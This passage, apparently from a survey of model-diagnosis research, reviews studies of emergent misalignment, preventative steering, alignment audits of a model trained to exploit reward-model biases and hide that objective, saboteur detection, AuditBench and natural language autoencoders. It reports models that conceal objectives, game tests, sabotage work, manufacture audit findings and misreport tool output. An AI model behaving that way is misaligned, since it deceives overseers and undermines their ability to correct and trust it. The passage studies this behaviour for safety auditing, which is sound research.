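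The first of their two studies used a model that had become broadly misaligned after OpenAI fine-tuned it on inaccurate health information. The researchers collected 35 pairs of answers and took the 100 features with the largest average difference in attribution. The second study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, a fault they call undesirable validation. In both studies, they used steering to test these features against the 100 features whose activity differed most between the faulty model and a healthy one. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

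The same feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing called "provocative", ranked first in both studies. It is most active on long, heated political arguments and promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. The 53% is presumably in percentage points, since the model had no misalignment before steering.

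### A cause or a lever

Even if a feature can produce a behaviour, it may not have caused that behaviour in a given case. Dupre la Tour and Mossing respond that attribution, unlike the gradient alone, gives almost no weight to a feature that was no more active than usual on the prompt.

This is a good reason to prefer attribution for choosing which features to investigate, but the estimate still needs a test, and steering is not quite the right one. The 53% and 40% figures come from adding the feature to healthy models, so they measure what it can cause. Subtracting a feature from a faulty model is more informative, but a strong subtraction can push the feature far below its normal level and might override a fault that started elsewhere, much as a ROME edit may override a fact stored in another layer. A more direct test of the claim would be to set the provocative feature to its average in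 each faulty model and count how many bad answers remained.

There are also two possible explanations for why the feature came first in both studies. Broad misalignment and undesirable validation may share an internal cause. Or the feature may generally make answers more extreme, turning questionable advice into dangerous advice and polite agreement into enthusiastic endorsement. If the bad answers in the pairs were more emphatic than the good ones, a feature for emphasis would rank highly in both studies. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe the overlap as surprising and don't explain it.

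The experiments by Vetter and colleagues make the lever reading more plausible. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, steering a healthy model with one feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad data had produced at most 35%. Steering with a feature can evidently cause more misalignment than the fine-tuning that the feature is supposed to explain. How strongly a feature caused misalignment also did not predict how well it could remove it. In two of the four models, the feature that caused the most misalignment did not consistently correct the fine-tuned versions. Strengthening good features often worked as well as weakening bad ones. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature related to the assistant's role cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%.

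The choice of features mattered, however. Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features per model drawn at random from the 200 that had increased most. In the three models for which they give averages, the random features caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features they had chosen by reading the descriptions.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, came closer to a removal test. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. In each copy they picked the five attention heads that moved its activations furthest towards misalignment. While each copy wrote its answers, they replaced the output of those heads with what the same heads in the original model would have produced. Unlike steering, this uses only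 values that the original model computes.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers (%) | Five chosen heads restored (%) | Random heads restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three models, which suggests that different bad data can affect behaviour through some of the same parts of a model. But each figure for the chosen heads is based on 144 answers to only nine prompts, and the medical model kept more than half of its misalignment. The result also does not show that those heads carry a persona.

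In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that fine-tuning switches on a general evil character, since the model should then misbehave about equally on all sorts of prompts. They tested 822 prompts and found that a fine-tuned model behaved worst on those whose activations in the original model were closest to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content cut misalignment by about half on average.

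They also compared directions in the activations of Olmo, an open model. A copy fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating a misalignment direction taken from that copy reduced the rate to 1.30%. Ablating the direction taken from another copy, trained on insecure code, raised it to 15.28%, so the two copies had not simply acquired the same fault.

This is strong evidence against a single misalignment direction that works for every model. It is weaker evidence against personas in general, because a model could learn to play a bad character mainly in settings that resemble its training data, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results. Li and colleagues also prompted models to act evil and found an average correlation with distance of only −0.08, but the correlations for the four models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69.

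OpenAI's toxic persona diagnosis passes four of the six tests: reproduction, location, isolated change and origin. It passes on origin because the researchers had chosen the bad data. The pass on isolated change is weak, for the reasons that apply to all steering. Wang and colleagues checked that steered answers stayed coherent, but did not check whether the model kept its other abilities or whether the steered models misbehaved on prompts resembling the training data.

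### Keeping the fault from forming

Once researchers know which features fine-tuning will strengthen, they can try to prevent it. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which extends the idea behind SHIFT from a small classifier to a whole language model. A person reads the candidate directions and marks the unwanted ones, and the developer ablates them throughout fine-tuning so that training cannot lower the loss by using them. They report about a tenfold reduction in misaligned answers, with no drop in performance on the task in the training data. The main drawback is that someone has to recognise the unwanted concepts before training starts.

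Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, deliberately adds the unwanted trait during training. The developer first has the model answer the same questions twice, once instructed to be evil and once instructed to be helpful. The average difference in activations between the two sets of answers is called a persona vector. The developer adds this vector to the activations at one layer during fine-tuning and removes it when training ends.

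Suppose the trait has strength 0 in the original model, and the bad examples pull it towards 4. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply all 4. If the developer adds a vector that supplies 3 throughout training, the weights need to supply only 1, which remains after the developer removes the vector. A vector that supplies 5 would make the weights supply −1, so the trait would end up slightly weaker than in the original model. In practice the match is less exact, because the examples pull in many directions at once.

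Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B with four sets of bad data. The table gives the percentages of misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions on the subject of the training data.

| Training data | General: ordinary | General: steered | Same subject: ordinary | Same subject: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01 | 0.08 | 51.60 | 51.28 |
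| Legal advice | 25.29 | 1.00 | 22.73 | 3.93 |
| Medical advice | 19.75 | 0.17 | 51.73 | 29.67 |
| Security advice | 26.25 | 1.75 | 16.83 | 6.17 |

The average reduction on general questions was 96.6%, and computing the vector took less than one hour on one graphics processor. However, as the last two columns show, on three of the four data sets the steered model also learned much less of the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. That behaviour was undesirable here, as with bad legal advice, but a company that sells fine-tuning needs a method that still lets models learn from customers' data. Steering did not reduce learning on harmless tasks with example answers, such as questions in Faroese.

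It failed badly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Ordinary training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With a weak evil vector, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38%. A likely reason is that the vector spoils the attempts the model learns from.

Kaczér and colleagues also found an alternative that needs no steering. They mixed in 5% ordinary, harmless examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models gave them a much lower probability than a healthy model did. This reduced misalignment by 94.3% and left the narrow learning intact. On these tests, knowing the internal direction gave little advantage over choosing the data well. But Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in harmless data can hide misalignment, so the reduction might be smaller on prompts closer to the bad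 examples.

Preventative steering can also change behaviour unintentionally. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied it to three models while training them on data that showed either sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) or hallucination (invented facts). General knowledge scores barely moved, but the traits were hard to suppress. Hallucination stayed at 70% or above on every model even with the strongest steering. This contradicts Kaczér and colleagues less than it seems to, because the training data here directly taught the trait.

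The larger changes were in how the models responded to harmful requests. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on hallucinations, the success rate of a standard set of attacks fell from 91.2% to 6.3% as the steering got stronger. Much of this drop may only have reversed damage from the fine-tuning, which had weakened refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama it raised the success rate of the same attacks from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another test fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small shifts in Llama could be noise, but the drop in Qwen is far too large to be noise.

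## Searching a model for a hidden objective planted by researchers

In March 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it. Unlike the researchers who studied the gender classifier and OpenAI's misaligned models, these teams did not know how training had caused the fault and had to work it out themselves. Three teams succeeded, mainly by finding the documents that had taught the model about its objective.

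Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) calls this kind of investigation an alignment audit. The target was a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known fault so they can test methods of finding it.

### A model that exploits its grader

Developers often train chatbots on human ratings. People cannot rate every answer a chatbot writes during training, so developers train another network, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. The chatbot then learns by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes a systematic error, the chatbot can learn to exploit it.

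Anthropic invented 52 errors of this kind, which it called reward-model biases. In one, reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. In others, they favour unnecessary decimal places or answers that end by recommending a film.

Anthropic first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that described the 52 biases as real. This alone did not make the model exploit them. The company then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other five. The model still readily admitted to aiming for a high score, so the company also trained it never to give the reason for its odd behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

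The researchers used the five held-out biases to test what the model had learned. If it had picked up 47 separate habits, it would have had no reason to show the other five. Chocolate in omelettes and film recommendations, for example, are linked only by the claim that reward models like both. The finished model exploited the held-out biases, along with new ones that the researchers described to it during testing. Anthropic concluded that the model's objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. However, the documents also described language models exploiting the biases, so the model may have learned in part to behave like the AI systems it had read about.

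### Four blind teams

Anthropic kept the people who had trained the model strictly apart from the four teams. The teams had different levels of access to the model, and three received a representative sample of its training data while the fourth received none. After a period of open investigation, Anthropic told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of everything else the model did for the same reason. The root cause was that the model had learned to exploit errors in reward models, and the correct answer also included the full list of biases.

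Auditors easily noticed the odd behaviour, but asking the model about it directly did not help much. If an auditor asked why there was chocolate in a sushi recipe, the model might answer that the chocolate added depth of flavour. Indirect prompts gave better clues. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the start of a private note for it, ending with a reminder of what not to mention, it sometimes continued the note by naming reward models.

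The winning teams succeeded once they found the very small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then get the whole list by reading those documents or by asking the model about reward-model biases. One researcher on the best-performing team found the documents in 90 minutes.

Only the team without training data failed. Anthropic calls access to the data crucial, which fits how the others won, but it also warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. The teams also had different access to the model, and a commenter on the announcement doubted that the losing team was as good at extracting secrets as professional jailbreakers. The data may not be necessary, either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that AI agents can diagnose the same model without the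 data if they have a tool that translates activations into sentences.

### What the SAEs contributed

The team that needed only 90 minutes used an SAE. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature was most active on training texts about reward-model biases, which led the researcher directly to the documents.

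Anthropic found the documents equally well with semantic search, using the same sentence as the query. Semantic search ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query and does not use the audited model's activations. It worked because the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways. The SAE had therefore not necessarily revealed information that the model had but did not disclose, as it first appeared.

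The SAE was more useful for explaining a particular behaviour. An auditor who searches the training data with the text of a chocolate omelette recipe finds more recipes. But while the model writes such a recipe, SAE features for reward-model biases are active alongside features for cooking. Anthropic switched the bias features on and off and found that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

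This connects one odd behaviour to a feature, and the feature to a set of training documents, which is close to what a root-cause investigation should do. However, the researchers made this comparison after the game, when they already knew the answer. They say their work does not yet show whether looking inside models helps with audits in practice.

### Eight techniques compared

The comparison with semantic search was part of a follow-up study of eight techniques, some of which no team had used in the game. Besides reading features and searching the data, Anthropic examined ways to get the model to write as someone other than the assistant. Anthropic had trained the model to hide its objective when writing as the assistant, but not in other roles.

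In one technique, the model writes the user's next message. In another, it continues a third-person account of an assistant that is behaving strangely. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first technique originally revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%.

Low rates like these can still be useful, because an auditor can draw many samples. If a technique works at rate *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* samples is revealing is

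$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 20 samples, the chance of getting at least one revealing sample is about 91% for the third-person account and 21% for the user's message. The auditor still has to recognise that sample among the others, which is harder for someone who has never heard of reward-model biases.

Part of this success came from the way Anthropic had built the model. With an empty prompt, it wrote about the biases in 2.4% of samples, twice the rate when it wrote the user's message. One of the researchers explained that this was an artefact of their training method, and that the rate would have been about zero if they had mixed the documents into the model's original training text.

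The diagnosis passes four of the six tests: reproduction, location, isolated change and origin. It passes on origin because the winning teams found the documents themselves. The evidence for isolated change comes from the follow-up study. The exercise ended without a repair, so it could not test the other two, preservation and no return.

### A copy that kept its secret better

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues published a copy of the model organism based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, so that other researchers could practise on it. They used Anthropic's documents, then trained the model to prefer whichever answer in a pair exploited more biases. Training on pairs carried over to the held-out biases better than training on high-scoring answers alone.

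To teach the model to conceal its objective, the researchers had Claude invent conversations meant to extract a confession. Sometimes Claude also had the list of biases or wrote the opening words of the model's replies. The researchers then trained the model to prefer answers that kept the objective secret. Afterwards, the rate of confession was close to zero in every setting, and also with the two role-playing techniques, which the training had not covered.

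The researchers then examined the model with a ready-made SAE that had not been trained on the documents about the biases. Anthropic had trained its own SAE partly on those documents, which probably made it easier for features about the biases to form. The researchers added up each feature's activation at the token that introduces the assistant's replies, over many prompts, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these was active on the words where the model exploited a bias, such as a needless decimal place or an appeal to vote, and also on the documents themselves.

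The researchers say they are unsure whether this feature would have led an auditing team to the objective. They could recognise the pattern because they already knew the biases. In the original Llama, the same feature is mostly active on technical text about subjects such as chemistry and machine learning, which gives little hint of the objective. The researchers also do not report ablating the feature to test whether it causes the biased behaviour. Removing GPT-2's feature 17,491 fixed nothing, even though that feature was also active in nearly the right places.

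### Catching saboteurs

Teams of people are slow and can play each game only once, so later tests have relied more on AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found seven of ten planted behaviours.

In January 2026, Anthropic tested the kind of audit it runs on new Claude models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions for comparison. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours, using only evidence from the models' behaviour, and was more than 97% confident about each saboteur.

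On its own, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder faults. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour, so one that did might well have escaped detection. The auditor also only had to identify the saboteurs, without explaining what had made them sabotage.

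### Fifty-six models and a choice of tools

A month later, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. The stronger method used confessions as examples of what to avoid, while the weaker one only showed the model good answers. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

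The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most settings it had one additional tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool. The table shows some of the overall success rates.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Success (%) |
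|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, many generated prompts | No | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's message, many generated prompts | No | 53.2 |
| Continuing a reply the auditor began, many generated prompts | No | 51.6 |
| Summaries from an automated auditing program | No | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3 |

The three best tools all had a second language model write a varied set of prompts. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

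Five tools used the model's internals, including sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. With the weaker concealment training, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, and from 33.5% to 34.4% on models trained on conversations. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points respectively. Across all 56 models, the average change was close to zero.

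SAEs did help in one case. On a model trained to criticise AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with an SAE, which showed it features related to regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

The internal tools sometimes produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty misled the agent, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent investigated them.

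Even a success in AuditBench is only part of a diagnosis, because the agent had to say what the model did but not why. The teams in Anthropic's game had to explain the cause as well.

### Comparing neurons before and after

None of the internal tools in AuditBench compared the faulty model with an earlier version. Shone and Dunlap based the auditing methods they published in November 2026 on that comparison, which they made neuron by neuron, as in their study of unlearning. Each neuron in an MLP adds one fixed direction to the model's activations, in proportion to how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons using the passages that activated them most, automatically written descriptions, and readouts of what they contributed to the output.

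They applied this method to models with backdoors (bad behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger), to emergent misalignment, and to subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the behaviours from the weights. The method works without a trained dictionary or labelled examples, but it requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared.

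*Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* also compares a model before and after fine-tuning. The researchers ran both versions on unrelated text and took the difference between their activations on the first few tokens. These differences were enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, and an agent that used them far outperformed agents that could only question the model.

### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

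These comparisons may work so well because the faults were planted. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* attributes the traces partly to overfitting, since they weakened when the researchers mixed in unrelated conversations or used fewer examples, and warns that such models may be unrealistic test cases. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds that fine-tuning concentrates its changes in one main direction of the difference between the old and new weights. A fault that developed gradually, during training on many subjects at once, may leave no such trace.

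The auditing game had a similar weakness. A small set of documents explained everything that was wrong with the model, and Anthropic says auditors cannot expect that in real life. A commenter pointed out that a hidden behaviour might instead arise during reinforcement learning. The training data would then not describe it, so the search used to win the game would find nothing.

The way researchers plant a fault affects how often tools find it. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group a model with a naturally occurring fault would resemble.

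The usual defence of planting a fault is that researchers can check an explanation against a known cause only if the fault was planted. A team in the auditing game could win only if its answer matched what Anthropic had done, so a plausible story was not enough. With a natural fault, investigators may stop at the first convincing explanation.

Because researchers know what they planted, they can also identify false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded AI auditors for finding concerning behaviour, and the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings. When the researchers instead rewarded them for detecting a planted fault, the auditors learned to state conclusions they had not established. The researchers got better results by having a judge compare two audits of the same model, and they had to include models without a planted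 fault to keep false alarms rare.

An investigator can check the diagnosis of a natural fault by changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the failure stops, or by using the diagnosis to predict new failures, as Tim Coe did with the Pentium. But nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with an ordinary model, so researchers need to plant faults to measure the share that an audit misses.

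Researchers often train models to deny their planted faults, whereas the models with emergent misalignment showed their fault in answer to ordinary questions. A planted fault may therefore be unusually hard to find by questioning and unusually easy to find in the weights. That should have favoured the internal tools in AuditBench, but the best prompting tools still beat them. A better auditor might change this result, since Haiku 4.5 failed to use some of the evidence it had. Rosu and Wang trained a version of Haiku 4.5 that matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their main measure of auditing, and the improvement carried over to models from AuditBench.

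## A model that answered English prompts in Russian

While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. Nobody had planted this fault, so the researchers had no known answer to check their diagnosis against. They used a new tool to read the model's activations, guessed what kind of training data could be responsible, and later found data of that kind.

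Anthropic first described the investigation in February 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A system card is the safety report that the company publishes with a new model. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained how the tool works and added the part about the training data.

### Putting activations into words

The tool is a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Someone has to name the features that an SAE finds, whereas an NLA rewrites an activation as a few short paragraphs of English. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study:

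- The verbalizer receives one activation, inserted into a fixed prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it, called a reading here.
- The reconstructor receives only the reading and tries to calculate the original activation from it.

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers cannot train the verbalizer on right answers. They train both models to reduce the reconstruction error instead. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the reconstructor's version of it, then

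$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training, with the original activation as its target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several readings of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

The researchers report the result as the share of variance recovered, which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

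$$\text{share recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss}}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This loss doesn't require the readings to be true, or even to be in readable English, so the two models could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read many texts and write down what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these summaries, after which the two models could recover 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. They then began reinforcement learning, with a penalty that kept the readings readable. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing finished readings, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them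 into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### From Russian answers to the training data

In the published example, a person in distress wrote in English, and an early version of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. The readings referred to Russian several words before the message mentioned vodka, which might have suggested Russia. One reading described "a user message in broken English, likely translated from Russian". An SAE feature for Russia became active at the same word as the first of these readings. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

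They then searched for the names of languages in the readings from five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, one for each language. In each transcript, the name of the eventual language appeared in the readings long before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to infer on very little evidence that the user was a native speaker of that language.

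Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning data included Russian conversations in which someone had translated the users' messages into English but mistakenly left the answers in Russian. A model trained on such conversations would have to predict which English messages get a Russian answer, and its best clues would be the traces of Russian that survive translation. It might then detect such traces in messages that were never translated and answer them in Russian. The researchers searched for such data and found it.

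The guess had predicted something the researchers had not yet seen, much as Tim Coe's model of the Pentium predicted new errors. This is good evidence, but a large training set probably contains many kinds of faulty data, and finding one kind does not show how much it contributed to the failure. Neither the paper nor the system card reports retraining the model without the faulty conversations, so it is not known whether removing them ended the failure. The system card says that "earlier versions" switched languages, which suggests that the problem became rarer, but it does not mention a fix. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that the data caused the switching, while the paper says only that the data corroborated the hypothesis.

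The researchers also do not report changing the internal cause, although an NLA offers a way to do it. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, and the readings at the end of the first line suggested that it was preparing to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the reading to describe a mouse and some cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In a second experiment, a prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the reading made the model give odd numbers more often. A similar edit, changing a Russian speaker to an English speaker, would have tested whether the model's estimate of the user's native language caused the Russian answers.

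The language diagnosis therefore passes three of the six tests: reproduction, location and origin. In NASA's terms, the origin is a "probable" cause.

### A sum worked out before the tool ran

In the same audit, the researchers diagnosed a second failure. Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a software tool's output when that output was surprising. In one case, the user gave it a simple calculation whose answer was 491 and asked it to run the code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number.

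This could have been deception. The system prompt had told the model that users could not see the tool's output, though it had also told the model to report results accurately. The researchers took the possibility seriously because they had looked at the SAE features early on and found some related to deception.

They investigated it with an attribution graph, a diagram in which the points are features and the arrows are estimated effects. To build one, researchers apply attribution repeatedly, working backwards from one output. They estimate how much each active feature contributed to the output, then how much earlier features contributed to those features, and so on.

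The graph showed two routes to the answer. One started from a feature for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's output. The other started from a feature for numbers ending in 91, which was active on the user's question. The model had worked out the sum while reading the question, before the tool ran. When the model wrote its report, attention heads copied information from both places, and the earlier answer had more influence.

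Similarly, deception appeared in the readings only after the model had wrongly reported the output as 491, and the SAE features for deception also became active after that. Because these signals came after the error, they can't have caused it. The researchers concluded that the model had not planned to deceive anyone but had registered the mismatch afterwards. When they had it write the user's next message, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

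This explains why the model wrote 491 better than it explains why the model did not mention 492. A person who had done the sum mentally might also trust their own answer, but we would expect them to say that the computer disagreed. The attribution graph is also only an estimate. The researchers do not describe ablating the feature for numbers ending in 91, which would show whether the model then reports 492. The diagnosis passes two tests, reproduction and location.

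Finding the internal cause could still keep a developer from making the wrong repair. If the model had planned to deceive the user, the developer would need to find out what had taught it to do so. If it had relied too heavily on its own arithmetic, training on examples of faulty tools might be enough.

### Readings that invent details

The readings contain many false statements. One reading of the carrot couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

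Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such claims against the texts. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or exact wording, and claims that recurred in the readings of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They therefore read for themes, give more weight to recurring claims, and check what they can against the text. Before relying on a conclusion, they look for support from another method, such as an attribution graph or a search of the training data.

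In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' readings. However, a separate language model that saw only a reading could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One example shows how both can be true. The text gave a singer's stage name and then his real name. The reading correctly indicated that a real name was being given, but supplied several names, all of them wrong.

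In the original paper, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults both increased as reconstruction improved.

The training objective does little to discourage false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by changing one claim in a reading to a false one. The right activation could be identified from 40 candidates 95.0% of the time with the original readings and 94.9% of the time with the falsified ones. The false claim increased the angular error of the reconstruction by 0.06 degrees, while substituting the reading of a different activation increased it by almost 24 degrees. A verbalizer trained on this error would therefore gain almost nothing by correcting the claim. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*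 (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same point as a philosophical objection, arguing that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. For example, "the tall man by the door" can direct someone to the right guest even if he only looks tall because he is standing on a step.

Training can reduce the false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The readings became substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the verbalizer mostly learned to be vague.

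These figures weaken the language diagnosis less than they might seem to. They concern statements about the text, which anyone can check. The text didn't support the statement that the user was a Russian speaker either, so such a check would have counted it as an invention, even though it was the most useful thing in the readings. Unlike the white jacket, that statement had other evidence behind it. It recurred throughout the transcript, a separately trained SAE had a matching feature, and it led the researchers to real data.

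### Whether the researchers needed the readings

An experienced developer might have thought of mistranslated training data without any special tool. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on the case studies in the NLA paper. The team included three of that paper's authors. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two Claude models, trained before the NLA paper came out, for their five best explanations. Each model made ten attempts.

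| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess right | Opus 4.1: in first three | Opus 4.5: first guess right | Opus 4.5: in first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching languages | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Misreporting the tool | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The last row refers to a third case, in which Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 as the answer to a problem although its working gave 24. Before anyone used an NLA on the model, Anthropic suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer from its training data.

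The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. A list of guesses is also less useful than evidence for one of them. In the language-switching case, the readings gave the researchers a reason to search for one particular kind of data. But if a chatbot can suggest the right hypothesis within a few tries, a tool like this must be useful mainly for telling right hypotheses from wrong ones.

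Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit on that question. They built an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompt to see what makes the behaviour stop. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was shown a short function called with the numbers 10 and 2. In 26 of 30 answers, it said the function returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The familiar input names "max" and "min" caused most of these errors, since only one answer in 30 was wrong after the system renamed them "a" and "b".

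The researchers then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to NLA readings did not improve the agent's predictions, and neither did access to SAEs. The readings usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they used readings to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Training beyond the early stage did not improve their results, and neither did a better design. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

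Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents change anything inside the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment the agents were supposed to predict. Their result is therefore not evidence against ablation or steering. They also suggest why tools for reading a model's internal state work better on models with planted faults. A planted fault often shows up in the readings as a concept that is missing from the prompt, such as reward models in a conversation about omelettes, and an auditor can notice that it does not belong. Most natural faults are caused by something in the prompt, so it is unremarkable when that appears in a reading. If this is right, the language switching was an unusually favourable natural case, because "Russian" appeared in the readings before anything in the message clearly pointed to Russia.

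### Back to the planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in reward models. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the model and use tools. The auditor succeeded if its report established that the model had learned that these errors were a documented phenomenon.

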